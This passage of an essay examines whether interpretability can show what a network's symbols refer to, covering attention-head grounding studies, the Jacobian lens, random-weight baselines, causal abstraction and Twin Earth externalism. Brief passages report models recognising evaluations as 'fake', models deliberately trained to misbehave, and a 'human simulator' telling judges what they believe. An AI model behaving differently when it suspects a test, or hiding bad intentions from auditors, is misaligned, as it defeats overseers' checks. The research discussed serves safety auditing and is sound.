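Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, tried to observe the connection itself as it formed. They used transcripts of adults talking with children, which include notes on what was happening in the room. Each word had two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so "book" in a description and "book" in conversation were as different to the network as any other two words. The researchers then measured how much a description containing the right object helped the network predict the spoken word. For 100 common nouns, they averaged

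log [P(spoken "book" | "book" in the scene) / P(spoken "book" | another object in the scene)]

over ten contexts for each noun and all 99 alternatives. The result was clearly positive for transformers and for a newer design called Mamba-2, but close to zero for an older type of recurrent network. Early in training, the words that benefited most were those whose two tokens often appeared near each other. That relationship later weakened while the benefit kept growing, so the networks had apparently learned more than which tokens occur together.

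The researchers traced the effect to particular attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. They identified "aggregate heads", in which at least 30% of the measured influence ran from the object in the scene to the position just before the spoken word. Late in training, a 12-layer network had about seven of these heads, mostly in the middle layers. Switching them off raised the average surprisal of the correct word, −log P, from 4.77 to 5.62. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads gave 4.76. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, switching off the aggregate heads made the correct word less than half as probable.

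Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment with transcripts can be seen as a study of symbol binding, or how symbols connect to one another, because a written note that there is a book in the room is still made of words. They repeated the experiment with photographs and conversations about them. A separate network, trained only on images, turned each photograph into activations for the language network to use. For the mismatched condition, an image generator painted over the object. The effect was smaller but followed the same pattern. Switching off the heads that drew at least 70% of their influence from the object's part of the image raised the surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while switching off random heads raised it to 8.11.

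This second experiment does test a connection to something outside language, and its interventions show which parts of the network carry that connection. But it tested only pictures of books under ordinary conditions. An aggregate head that responded to any flat rectangular object might have produced much the same result. The researchers saw similar heads in a full-sized model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, but described systematic tests at that scale as an open challenge.

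### Reading concepts the model doesn't say

In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic published results on much larger models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The paper introduces the Jacobian lens, which labels an internal state with the words it tends to make the model say, now or later. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate how a small change in its activations affects the final layer, and average this over positions and 1,000 texts:

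J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ]

Multiplying an activation vector by J_ℓ and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token in its vocabulary, without any manual annotation.

For example, a model has to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the vector for "spider" with the vector for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step like this one, swapping the vectors produced the answer that fit the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

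Swapping the middle concept took effect at an earlier depth than swapping the answer. This suggests that the model worked out the animal first and then used it, and it weakens the objection that the vector for "ant" simply contains a little of "6". The same vector could also change the answers to different questions. The researchers made the same swap, such as France for China, in prompts that asked for different facts about a country, and did the same with months, animals and numbers. The new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps failed most often when the lens had detected the original concept only weakly.

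The lens also misses a lot. In one test, a model read a passage in Spanish, and researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its internal state. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model then answered Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. The model evidently had another way of using the passage's language that didn't depend on the state the researchers had changed. Finding the label "Spanish" in a model therefore doesn't show that the label controls everything the model does with Spanish.

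These experiments are mostly about links between words. The lens labels a state "spider" because the state makes the model likely to say "spider", but this doesn't show whether the model applies that word to spiders. In one case in the paper, the lens does reveal that a model has recognised an image of a face, but the label is still one of the model's own words. This limitation would be serious in a driving system. If a network had swapped "pedestrian" and "red light", such a lens would label its response to pedestrians "red light", because the response produces that symbol.

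### Meanings found in untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found areas of its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had run so many comparisons that some were bound to look significant by chance. A researcher who tests 200 unrelated patterns at the usual 5% threshold should expect about ten of them to pass.

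Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on neural networks has a worse form of the same problem. They gave BERT, a language model, random weights and ran 300 film reviews through it. Several patterns in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe could predict this better than chance. The network had learned nothing about films or language, but even random weights preserve some information about which words went in, and a probe can learn to use it.

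Attribution maps can look just as sensible after researchers randomise the network's weights. Sparse autoencoders find features that seem meaningful even in random transformers, and *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that the usual automatic scores don't separate trained transformers from random ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the autoencoders themselves with random baselines. If a procedure would have produced a "pedestrian" feature whatever the network had learned, finding one gives engineers no reason to trust the symbol.

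The obvious remedy is to run the same analysis on an untrained copy of the network and count only what the trained one adds. Méloux and colleagues tried this for probes, and it removed some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller. The main Othello result easily meets this test, with an error of 1.7% for the trained network and more than 25% for the untrained one. Wu and colleagues' comparison with random heads is a similar precaution. But Méloux and colleagues call this control "a very low bar", because beating a random network doesn't show that an explanation is the only one that fits the trained network.

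### Two explanations of one network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that such explanations are often not unique. Some researchers look for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour, and then interpret it. Others start with a possible algorithm and look for activations that match it. In the experiments, one behaviour had several circuits, one circuit had several interpretations, one network matched several algorithms, and one algorithm matched several places in a network.

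A network with two internal units is enough to show how this happens. Suppose unit A turns on for human shapes and unit B for upright objects near the kerb. The output is "pedestrian" if either is on. In the researcher's images, every pedestrian stands at the kerb and nothing else does, so A and B always agree. She considers two explanations, that the output copies A and that it copies B, and tries them on an image of a pedestrian:

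| Intervention | Actual output | If the output copies A | If the output copies B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | On | On | On |
| Switch off B | On | On | Off |
| Switch off A | On | Off | On |
| Switch off both | Off | Off | Off |

The usual test of a circuit is to switch off everything outside it and see whether the behaviour survives. If units A and B can each produce the behaviour, a circuit containing either one alone passes this test. But a researcher who switches off one unit at a time will conclude that neither matters, because the other still produces the behaviour. Something similar happens in large networks. Méloux and colleagues cite 2023 work on the "hydra effect", in which removing an apparently important component doesn't change the behaviour because other parts take over.

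More interventions would help, because only the correct account, that either unit is enough, predicts all four rows. But with 20 units, there are more than a million combinations to switch off. Even the complete table doesn't show what A and B respond to. In her images, both were on for every pedestrian and off otherwise, so she could call either of them "pedestrian". The choice matters outside those images, because B responds to a post at the kerb but not to a person in the middle of the road.

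Méloux and colleagues describe the general problem as one of identifiability. A researcher has to specify which questions an explanation should answer, which explanations she will consider, and how she will measure their errors. If more than one explanation has the lowest error, she can't tell from the evidence which to believe. They point out that the question of how often a system is right on a given source of test images avoids this problem because it has a single correct answer. That favours Krueger's empirical work.

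### When the map does the work

Whether a network counts as carrying out an algorithm can depend on which explanations the researcher considers. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined causal abstraction, one of the more demanding standards for making that judgment. The researcher chooses a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. She then replaces part of the activations with values from another input, makes the corresponding change in the algorithm, and checks whether the two outputs still agree. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can take any form, then under fairly weak assumptions a network matches any algorithm that gives the same outputs.

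The main assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. Suppose an untrained network has one unit, with these activations for four scenes:

| Scene | Activation |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian by day | 0.3 |
| Empty road by day | 1.7 |
| Pedestrian at night | 2.2 |
| Empty road at night | 5.1 |

An unrestricted map can list 0.3 and 2.2 as "pedestrian" and the other two as "no pedestrian". It classifies every scene correctly, but all the information about pedestrians is in the list. A simple threshold can't do this because the pedestrian scenes lie on both sides of 1.7. Success with a threshold on many scenes is therefore better evidence that the network itself distinguishes scenes with pedestrians from those without.

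The experiments are consistent with the theorem. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Ann and Tom went out, Tom gave a drink to", where the answer is "Ann". With flexible maps, language models with random weights matched an algorithm for this task on 100% of the interventions, although they couldn't do the task. As training went on, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match. So a match through a simple map is still informative if researchers have a reason to expect the network to store information simply.

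Most researchers assume that networks encode concepts linearly, and use only linear maps to find them. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no large pretrained language model is known to store a variable it uses in a non-linear form, though small networks have done so. Sutter and colleagues cite what they consider strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. If they are right, linear methods will miss those concepts. More complicated maps might find them, but researchers have not agreed how complicated a map can be before it computes the concept itself instead of finding it in the network. The Othello experiments offer some hope of avoiding this problem, because better labels removed the need for a complicated probe.

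### Whether inspection is circular

The two-unit network suggests a more basic objection to Wentworth's claim. To call a direction "tree", someone has to compare it with trees, usually in annotated images. If every tree in those images is green and nothing else is, a probe will give identical scores to a direction for trees and a direction for green things. The same gap in the data could have led the network to learn the wrong symbol. In that case, inspecting the network can't justify more confidence than the labelled examples already did.

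The objection still applies to methods that use no annotations during training. People name a sparse autoencoder's features by looking at examples, and the Jacobian lens takes its names from the model's outputs. Interventions only partly help, because they show how a state affects the rest of the network but not what outside the network activates it. For example, if a tree detector relies on a direction that responds to anything green, switching that direction on would still make it report a tree.

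Even so, researchers can learn things from inspection that they could not learn from the labels alone. In the Othello network, "black" and "mine" carry the same information once you know whose turn it is, and they lead to the same legal moves, so scoring the network's moves would not show which one it uses. Nanda and colleagues looked at how the network stored the board and found that it did not use the labels people had started with. They also unexpectedly found a representation of which discs had just changed colour. When they removed it for a single disc, the network's predictions moved towards the legal moves for the board with that disc unflipped.

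Interventions can also create situations that no ordinary input produces, such as Li and colleagues' impossible boards. This matters most when a model may recognise that it is being tested. The Anthropic researchers found that the lens sometimes showed words like "fake" and "fictional" during an evaluation, and that removing these representations could lead the model to behave harmfully when it otherwise hadn't. Testers who looked only at the model's answers would have had no direct way to switch off that recognition.

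Inspection can also suggest new tests. A researcher who discovers that two separate units feed the "pedestrian" symbol might look for images that activate one but not the other, to learn how the units differ. If some of those images show posts instead of pedestrians, she has found a weakness that nobody had thought to test for. She still has to look at the images to see that they show posts, so her knowledge of pedestrians comes from outside the network, as it does in behavioural testing.

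The circularity objection is therefore right that inspection can't connect a symbol to the world without some outside evidence, but inspection can still add to that evidence. This doesn't show that inspection is necessary, because a tester with enough varied images might have come across the posts anyway.

### How much anyone has to understand

Researchers also disagree about whether large networks can be understood well enough for inspection to be useful. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that years of effort to explain networks from the bottom up have produced little. They compared large networks to other complex systems, whose behaviour people can't usually reduce to a short account of the parts. They recommended working from the top down instead, by studying how a whole network represents things like honesty and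 learning to control those representations.

If they are right, Reading 2 implies that nobody could be justifiably confident in the symbols of a large network. Their argument weakens Reading 3 much less, because the top-down approach they favour also involves finding out what internal states stand for.

The usual defence of interpretability is that partial understanding is enough, as Ryan Greenblatt argued to Krueger. Results from the Jacobian lens provide some support, because they suggest that a small part of a network can have most of the influence on a particular kind of answer. The states the lens picks out never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the models' activations. For 90 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, the researchers split the models' representation of the missing concept into a part the lens could read and a much larger remainder. Swapping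 the readable part changed the answer as expected 61% of the time, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder and 6% for swapping the remainder while keeping the readable part fixed.

Partial understanding is better suited to finding a faulty symbol than to certifying a good one, so how far this defence goes depends on which the engineers want to do. A symbol is correctly grounded only if the system never misses a pedestrian and reports only pedestrians. In the two-unit network, an engineer who doesn't know about B can still conclude that the system never misses a pedestrian if she knows that A responds to every human shape and that nothing can cancel A's effect on the output. But that last condition is a claim about the rest of the network. To conclude that the system reports only pedestrians, she has to know about everything else that can turn the symbol on, and in a large network that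 could be almost anything.

Anthropic's position in 2026 is consistent with this. Its paper calls the lens a natural tool for auditing model safety, and reports that it revealed signs of bad intentions in two models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. The paper also calls the lens imperfect. It gives only an approximate and incomplete picture, the basic version can't name a concept that takes more than one token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares what the lens reveals to the small part of our mental activity that we can access. An auditor who finds "trick" or "secretly" in a reading has good reason to investigate. If she finds nothing alarming, a cause of misbehavior may still lie in the much larger part of the network that the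 lens doesn't read.

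## Whether reference depends on things outside the network

Many philosophers of language would say that an auditor whose tools let her read every part of a network still might not know what its symbols refer to, because reference depends partly on things outside the network. Philosophers developed this view, called semantic externalism, for human speakers, and some have since applied it to AI systems.

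### Twin Earth

The best-known argument for externalism comes from Hilary Putnam's *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is not H₂O but a different compound, which he calls XYZ. It looks and tastes like water, quenches thirst, and goes by the name "water". In 1750, before anyone on either planet could tell the two liquids apart, a man on Earth has an exact double on Twin Earth. (Human bodies contain water, so the match can't be perfect, but the argument doesn't depend on that.)

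The two men have the same experiences and say the same things. Yet the man on Earth refers to H₂O when he says "water", and his double refers to XYZ. If someone handed the man on Earth a glass of XYZ and he called it water, he would be wrong, although he couldn't have found out. Putnam concluded that what is in a speaker's head doesn't determine what his words refer to.

What a word refers to can depend on other speakers as much as on the physical environment. Putnam said that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because some people in his community could tell them apart.

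### Two identical networks

Training is a calculation, so two teams that use the same software, starting weights and images in the same order can get exactly the same network. Suppose one team photographs people crossing the road. In another city nobody walks, but delivery robots that look just like people cross the road, and the inhabitants call them "pedestrians". By a coincidence as unlikely as Putnam's, the second team's photographs match the first team's pixel for pixel. An externalist who thinks that training history fixes reference would describe the two detectors like this:

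| | First city's detector | Second city's detector |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Identical to the other's | Identical to the other's |
| "Pedestrian" refers to | People | Robots |
| The symbol comes on for a person | Correct | Mistaken |
| The symbol comes on for a robot | Mistaken | Correct |

An inspector given both files but no record of their origin would find no difference between them. The Othello networks are close to a real example, because they would have been the same if the game had used different pieces.

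One objection to the parallel is that a network has no obvious intention about what it refers to. Putnam's speakers intend "water" to refer to whatever liquid is the same as the local samples, even if they don't know what makes it the same. Without such an intention, perhaps both detectors just represent human-shaped figures. Someone who thinks that networks don't refer to anything would attribute the whole difference between the detectors to the engineers' use of the word "pedestrian".

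Externalists also disagree about which outside facts matter. Suppose the first detector moves to the second city with its weights frozen. If training history fixes reference, the detector's symbol still refers to people, so applying it to a robot is always a mistake. If present surroundings and users count, the symbol may come to refer to robots once the local engineers rely on it to detect them, even though nothing inside the network has changed.

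### The vector grounding problem

The most detailed attempt to apply such theories to language models is *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), by the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière. They revised the paper in 2025, and a journal published the final version in February 2026. Language models compute with vectors and learn mainly from text, so Harnad's question about symbols also applies to vectors. The question is whether any of a model's internal states are about dogs or rainstorms, or whether they only relate to other vectors.

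A story by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller makes the sceptical answer seem plausible. Two castaways on neighbouring islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's version, the castaways might never notice the switch. But the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" stands for, so its messages seem to mean something only to the castaways.

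Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a model's states can have meaning that doesn't depend on a human interpreter. They call such meaning intrinsic, which can be misleading, because they allow it to depend on the state's relations to the outside world. They first separate five things that researchers call grounding, here applied to a representation of "dog":

- Referential grounding connects it to actual dogs.
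- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to sensory or motor representations in the same system, such as an image of a dog.
- Relational grounding connects it to representations of other words, such as "pet" and "furry".
- Communicative grounding is the process by which two speakers make sure they are using "dog" for the same thing.
- Epistemic grounding connects it to stored information about dogs, for instance in a database.

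"The Vector Grounding Problem" argues by elimination that only referential grounding can solve the problem. If "dog" is connected to an image, we still have to explain what makes the image about dogs. The same problem arises if the word is connected to other words, other speakers' representations or the contents of a database. The paper therefore treats Harnad's solution, which builds names on sensory representations, as incomplete. It makes an exception for logical words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they allow.

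*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) gives relational grounding a larger role. It argues that if reference arises in language models, it does so because people's use of words to refer has left relational traces in language, which training can turn into stable numerical relations. This view is compatible with the elimination argument if relations between words produce a model's connection to dogs but do not constitute it.

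### The two conditions

Coelho Mollo and Millière take their conditions for referential grounding from teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what a state represents by its function.

The first condition is that a state must be causally connected to the thing it represents and carry information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. This is too easy to meet on its own, because every effect carries information about its causes. The system must also use the state because of the information it carries.

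The second condition is historical. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts that pumped blood helped their owners survive and reproduce. Similarly, some cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges because evolution favoured them for carrying information about edges. Having a function makes error possible. Some drawings make people see a triangle whose edges aren't there. The edge-detecting cells misrepresent such a drawing when they respond to it, and information alone can't explain why that counts as a mistake.

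Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models meet the first condition because people who live in the world wrote the training text, and the world affected what they wrote. The connection is indirect, but most people also have only an indirect connection to enriched uranium and can still think about it.

The second condition is harder. A language model's immediate function is to predict the next token, and success at that depends only on text. But developers usually train models further to give answers that people prefer. In a simplified example, judges pick the more accurate of two answers, and training makes that answer more probable. This training therefore favours internal states that help the model get facts right. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that these states acquire the function of tracking the world, because an answer's accuracy depends on the world.

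They make a weaker claim about training on text alone, that it may be enough in narrow domains such as board games, where a network that predicts moves can benefit from tracking the board. Their evidence that networks track the board comes from mechanistic interpretability experiments like those on Othello.

By the same reasoning, cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A model that receives images may still represent only patterns of pixels, and attaching a language model to a robot doesn't give its words new referents. In a 2026 summary on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to newer robot models trained on a combination of images, language and movement. At least some of these models' internal states persist because they help the robot choose actions that succeed in the world. A driving system trained on the results of its own driving would be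 similar.

### What training selects for

The main objections concern the second condition. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that the states of a model trained only on text represent which words occur together, and that further training redirects them towards the beliefs people express in text and in their annotations of the model's outputs. On this view, the judges in the simplified example reward whatever they believe to be accurate.

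The difference matters whenever the judges are wrong. In the vault example, the human simulator outputs what a person watching the video would believe. If reference depends on what training selected for, and training selected for agreement with the judges, then the answer "the diamond is there" may be about what people would believe.

The same objection applies to a pedestrian detector trained on annotated images, whose symbol might mean "what annotators label as a pedestrian". One could reply that people's beliefs are about the world, so a state selected for matching those beliefs is usually also selected for matching the facts. But this doesn't determine whether the state refers to the beliefs or the facts when they differ. The objection has less force where the training signal doesn't come from anyone's judgement, for instance when a program checks whether a chess move is legal or a sensor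 registers a collision.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that only referential grounding is relevant, but doubts that teleosemantics can establish it for language models. The theory became credible by explaining animals without language, which evolution selected for functions such as feeding and fleeing. Language models were selected for using language adequately, and Cojocariu argues that they depend on human raters for their connection to the world. He also concludes that no test carried out in language could distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently good command of language.

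Coelho Mollo and Millière can answer that people also learn about distant things through other people's words, though they concede that a model's complete dependence on such words is a substantial difference. Cojocariu's conclusion about tests wouldn't apply directly to a driving system, which engineers can test on real streets.

Two readers of the Brains Blog summary raised broader objections. Wolfgang Stegemann wrote that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that making the causes more complicated doesn't change this in principle. This is a good objection to the claim that language models understand what they say, but Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly don't claim that. Wojciech Kryszak asked how a fine-tuned model differs from a simple industrial controller, whose states people also select because they guide successful behaviour. If there is no difference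 in principle, reference may be very common and so not very impressive. An engineer could accept that, since she only wants the symbol to stand for the right thing.

Teleosemantics has a more practical problem. If pedestrians and upright objects near the kerb always coincide in the training images, training favours a state that carries information about both, and its training history doesn't determine which of the two it was selected to track. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that philosophers' metaphysical worries about indeterminate content are misguided once we treat theories of content as scientific explanations. That may be reasonable when the aim is to explain behaviour, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether a car will notice a person in the middle of the road.

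Settling the function of the detector's symbol would not make the detector reliable. If the symbol has the function of tracking pedestrians but stays off for people on crutches, then under teleosemantics it can still refer to pedestrians while misrepresenting some of them. The car would be dangerous even though the symbol referred to what its designers intended.

### Extending theories of human reference

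Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever made a broader case for externalism about AI in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). In one of their examples, a bank's neural network called SmartCredit scores an applicant named Lucie, and the bank takes the score to mean that she is a high credit risk. Cappelen and Dever ask what makes the output about Lucie, or about credit risk, when the network only computes numbers.

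They start from existing externalist theories, but they think philosophers built too many human peculiarities into them. They recommend setting these aside and applying what remains to AI. For example, Saul Kripke held that a name refers to a person because someone once gave it to her and later speakers passed it on, each intending to use it as the previous speaker had. A network may have no such intentions, but its outputs could still have a history that leads back to particular people or properties. To find out what SmartCredit's output is about, we would then have to consider how the system came to produce it and how people use it, as well as what happens inside the system.

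It is hard to know how much of a theory of human reference to remove when applying it to a network. The history of a "pedestrian" symbol leads back to people in the street, but also to photographs of them and to annotators' decisions. A human speaker's intentions help select one of these as the referent. If we drop the intentions, something else has to help select it. Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open a more radical possibility, that the best theory of content for artificial networks differs substantially from theories designed for living things.

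They also suggest that a model's contents might be partly or wholly alien. A model could track real features of the world that help it predict or earn reward but match no human concept. This is the pointers problem again, so showing that a network's states refer to something would not show that they refer to what the designers intended.

### Vehicles and contents

Interpretability researchers often say they have found a "feature" for something, but "feature" can mean two different things. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend the standard philosophical distinction between a representation's vehicle and its content. The vehicle is the internal component that carries the representation, such as a neuron or a direction in activation space. The content is the external condition that the vehicle represents, such as a curve or the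 Golden Gate Bridge.

If a driving system has swapped its symbols for pedestrians and red lights, the internal state labelled "pedestrian" represents red lights. An inspector can locate that state exactly and trace its effect on the brakes without discovering the swap. Conversely, someone might establish from the system's behaviour that it distinguishes pedestrians from red lights without knowing which internal states carry the distinction.

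Williams and colleagues treat the two questions as connected. Following work in the philosophy of neuroscience, they say that understanding a part of a system requires looking at both how it works and what role it plays in the system's behaviour. This applies especially to representations, because a system uses them by exploiting a match between its internal components and conditions in its environment. Research on whether language models have beliefs shows why it matters how a system uses its representations. Williams and colleagues report Levinstein and Herrmann's finding that some probes for truth had learned features that merely correlated with truth in the training data. Marks and Tegmark responded to such concerns by collecting new data and intervening on the internal states that might represent truth. These interventions could make models treat false statements as true and vice versa.

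Some theories of content give internal structure a larger role. They hold that a set of internal states represents part of the world because relations among the states mirror relations among the things represented, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. But a map of one town could also fit another town with the same layout, so which town the map represents may also depend on its history or use.

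### Reading beliefs and goals from the inside

David Chalmers sets a more ambitious aim in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which is to interpret a system's mechanisms and behaviour in terms of propositional attitudes. These are states such as believing, wanting or assigning a probability to something that can be true or false. One of his central challenges is "thought logging", which means building tools that record a system's relevant attitudes over time.

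The log would need more than a label such as "pedestrian" for this. It would have to record whether the system represents that there is a pedestrian ahead or that there might soon be one, and whether it believes this or is trying to bring it about. As Williams and colleagues explain, drawing on Chalmers, describing a system by its features tends to hide these differences. Believing that a house is on fire is very different from intending to set it on fire, though both concern the same proposition.

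Chalmers's search for attitudes in a system's mechanisms need not conflict with externalism. He also considers methods based on psychosemantics, the study of what gives mental states their content, and many psychosemantic theories appeal to causal links with the environment or to a history of selection.

In his earlier paper *The Components of Content* (2002), he argued that a thought has two kinds of content. On Twin Earth, both men's thoughts about "water" share one kind, which depends only on what is inside the men and is roughly "the clear, drinkable liquid in the lakes and rivers around here". Their thoughts differ in the other kind, because the liquid that fits this description is H₂O on one planet and XYZ on the other. The environment therefore helps determine what the thoughts refer to, but it doesn't determine all of their content.

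For the two detectors, this would let a log written from internal states alone record the content they share, something like "a human-shaped figure of the kind found around here". The tool would need to know which city the network came from to add whether that means a person or a robot. Even the shared content can't be read directly from the weights, because someone still has to work out how the internal states relate to possible surroundings.

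### What fixes reference and how we find out

If externalism is right about AI systems, a network's internal structure alone can't settle what its symbols refer to. Symbols in two identical networks could refer to different things, and no improvement in the tools for inspecting the networks would reveal the difference. This limits what Wentworth could mean by interpretability, but he can accept the limit because he never said that examining the weights would be enough by itself.

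Even if reference depends partly on things outside the network, inspection may still be necessary. Under Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions, a state represents pedestrians only if it carries information about them and the system uses that information. A unit that responds to every pedestrian but has no effect on any later part of the network wouldn't represent pedestrians for the system, even if its surroundings and training history were the same as those of a unit that stops the car. Structural theories also make reference depend partly on what is inside the network. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a good theory of content for networks should identify which internal states carry content and help predict what happens when researchers intervene on them.

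These theories also don't imply that anyone has to inspect a network. According to them, reference depends partly on internal facts, but how people can learn those facts is a separate question. Whether a melon is ripe depends on what is inside it, but shoppers often find out by tapping it. In a neuro-symbolic system, the designers wrote the rules that connect the "pedestrian" symbol to the brakes, so they know that the car uses that symbol.

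A network's internals can be good evidence of what a symbol refers to even if they don't determine it. In the same way, a banknote is genuine only if the right authority issued it, and a perfect forgery would have the same paper and ink, but cashiers still check notes by looking at them because forgers rarely get everything right. If an inspector finds that a network's "pedestrian" symbol depends only on the colour of a small bright patch high in the image, she has a strong reason to suspect that it tracks red lights.

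Externalism therefore doesn't decide between Wentworth and Krueger, but it makes training records more important as evidence. If training history helps fix reference, the people who trained a network may already know a good deal about its symbols from their records of the data and the objective. That favours Krueger's view that confidence can come from outside the network. But a team that trained a network only on "stop" and "go" could have complete records and still not know whether the network's symbols were swapped.

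Someone who downloads a network without those records has the opposite problem. She can inspect and test it until she knows which images activate its "pedestrian" symbol, but according to a historical theory, she might still be wrong about what the symbol refers to. If the network came from the city of robots, its symbol would be wrong every time it activated for a person, even though her car would still stop for people.
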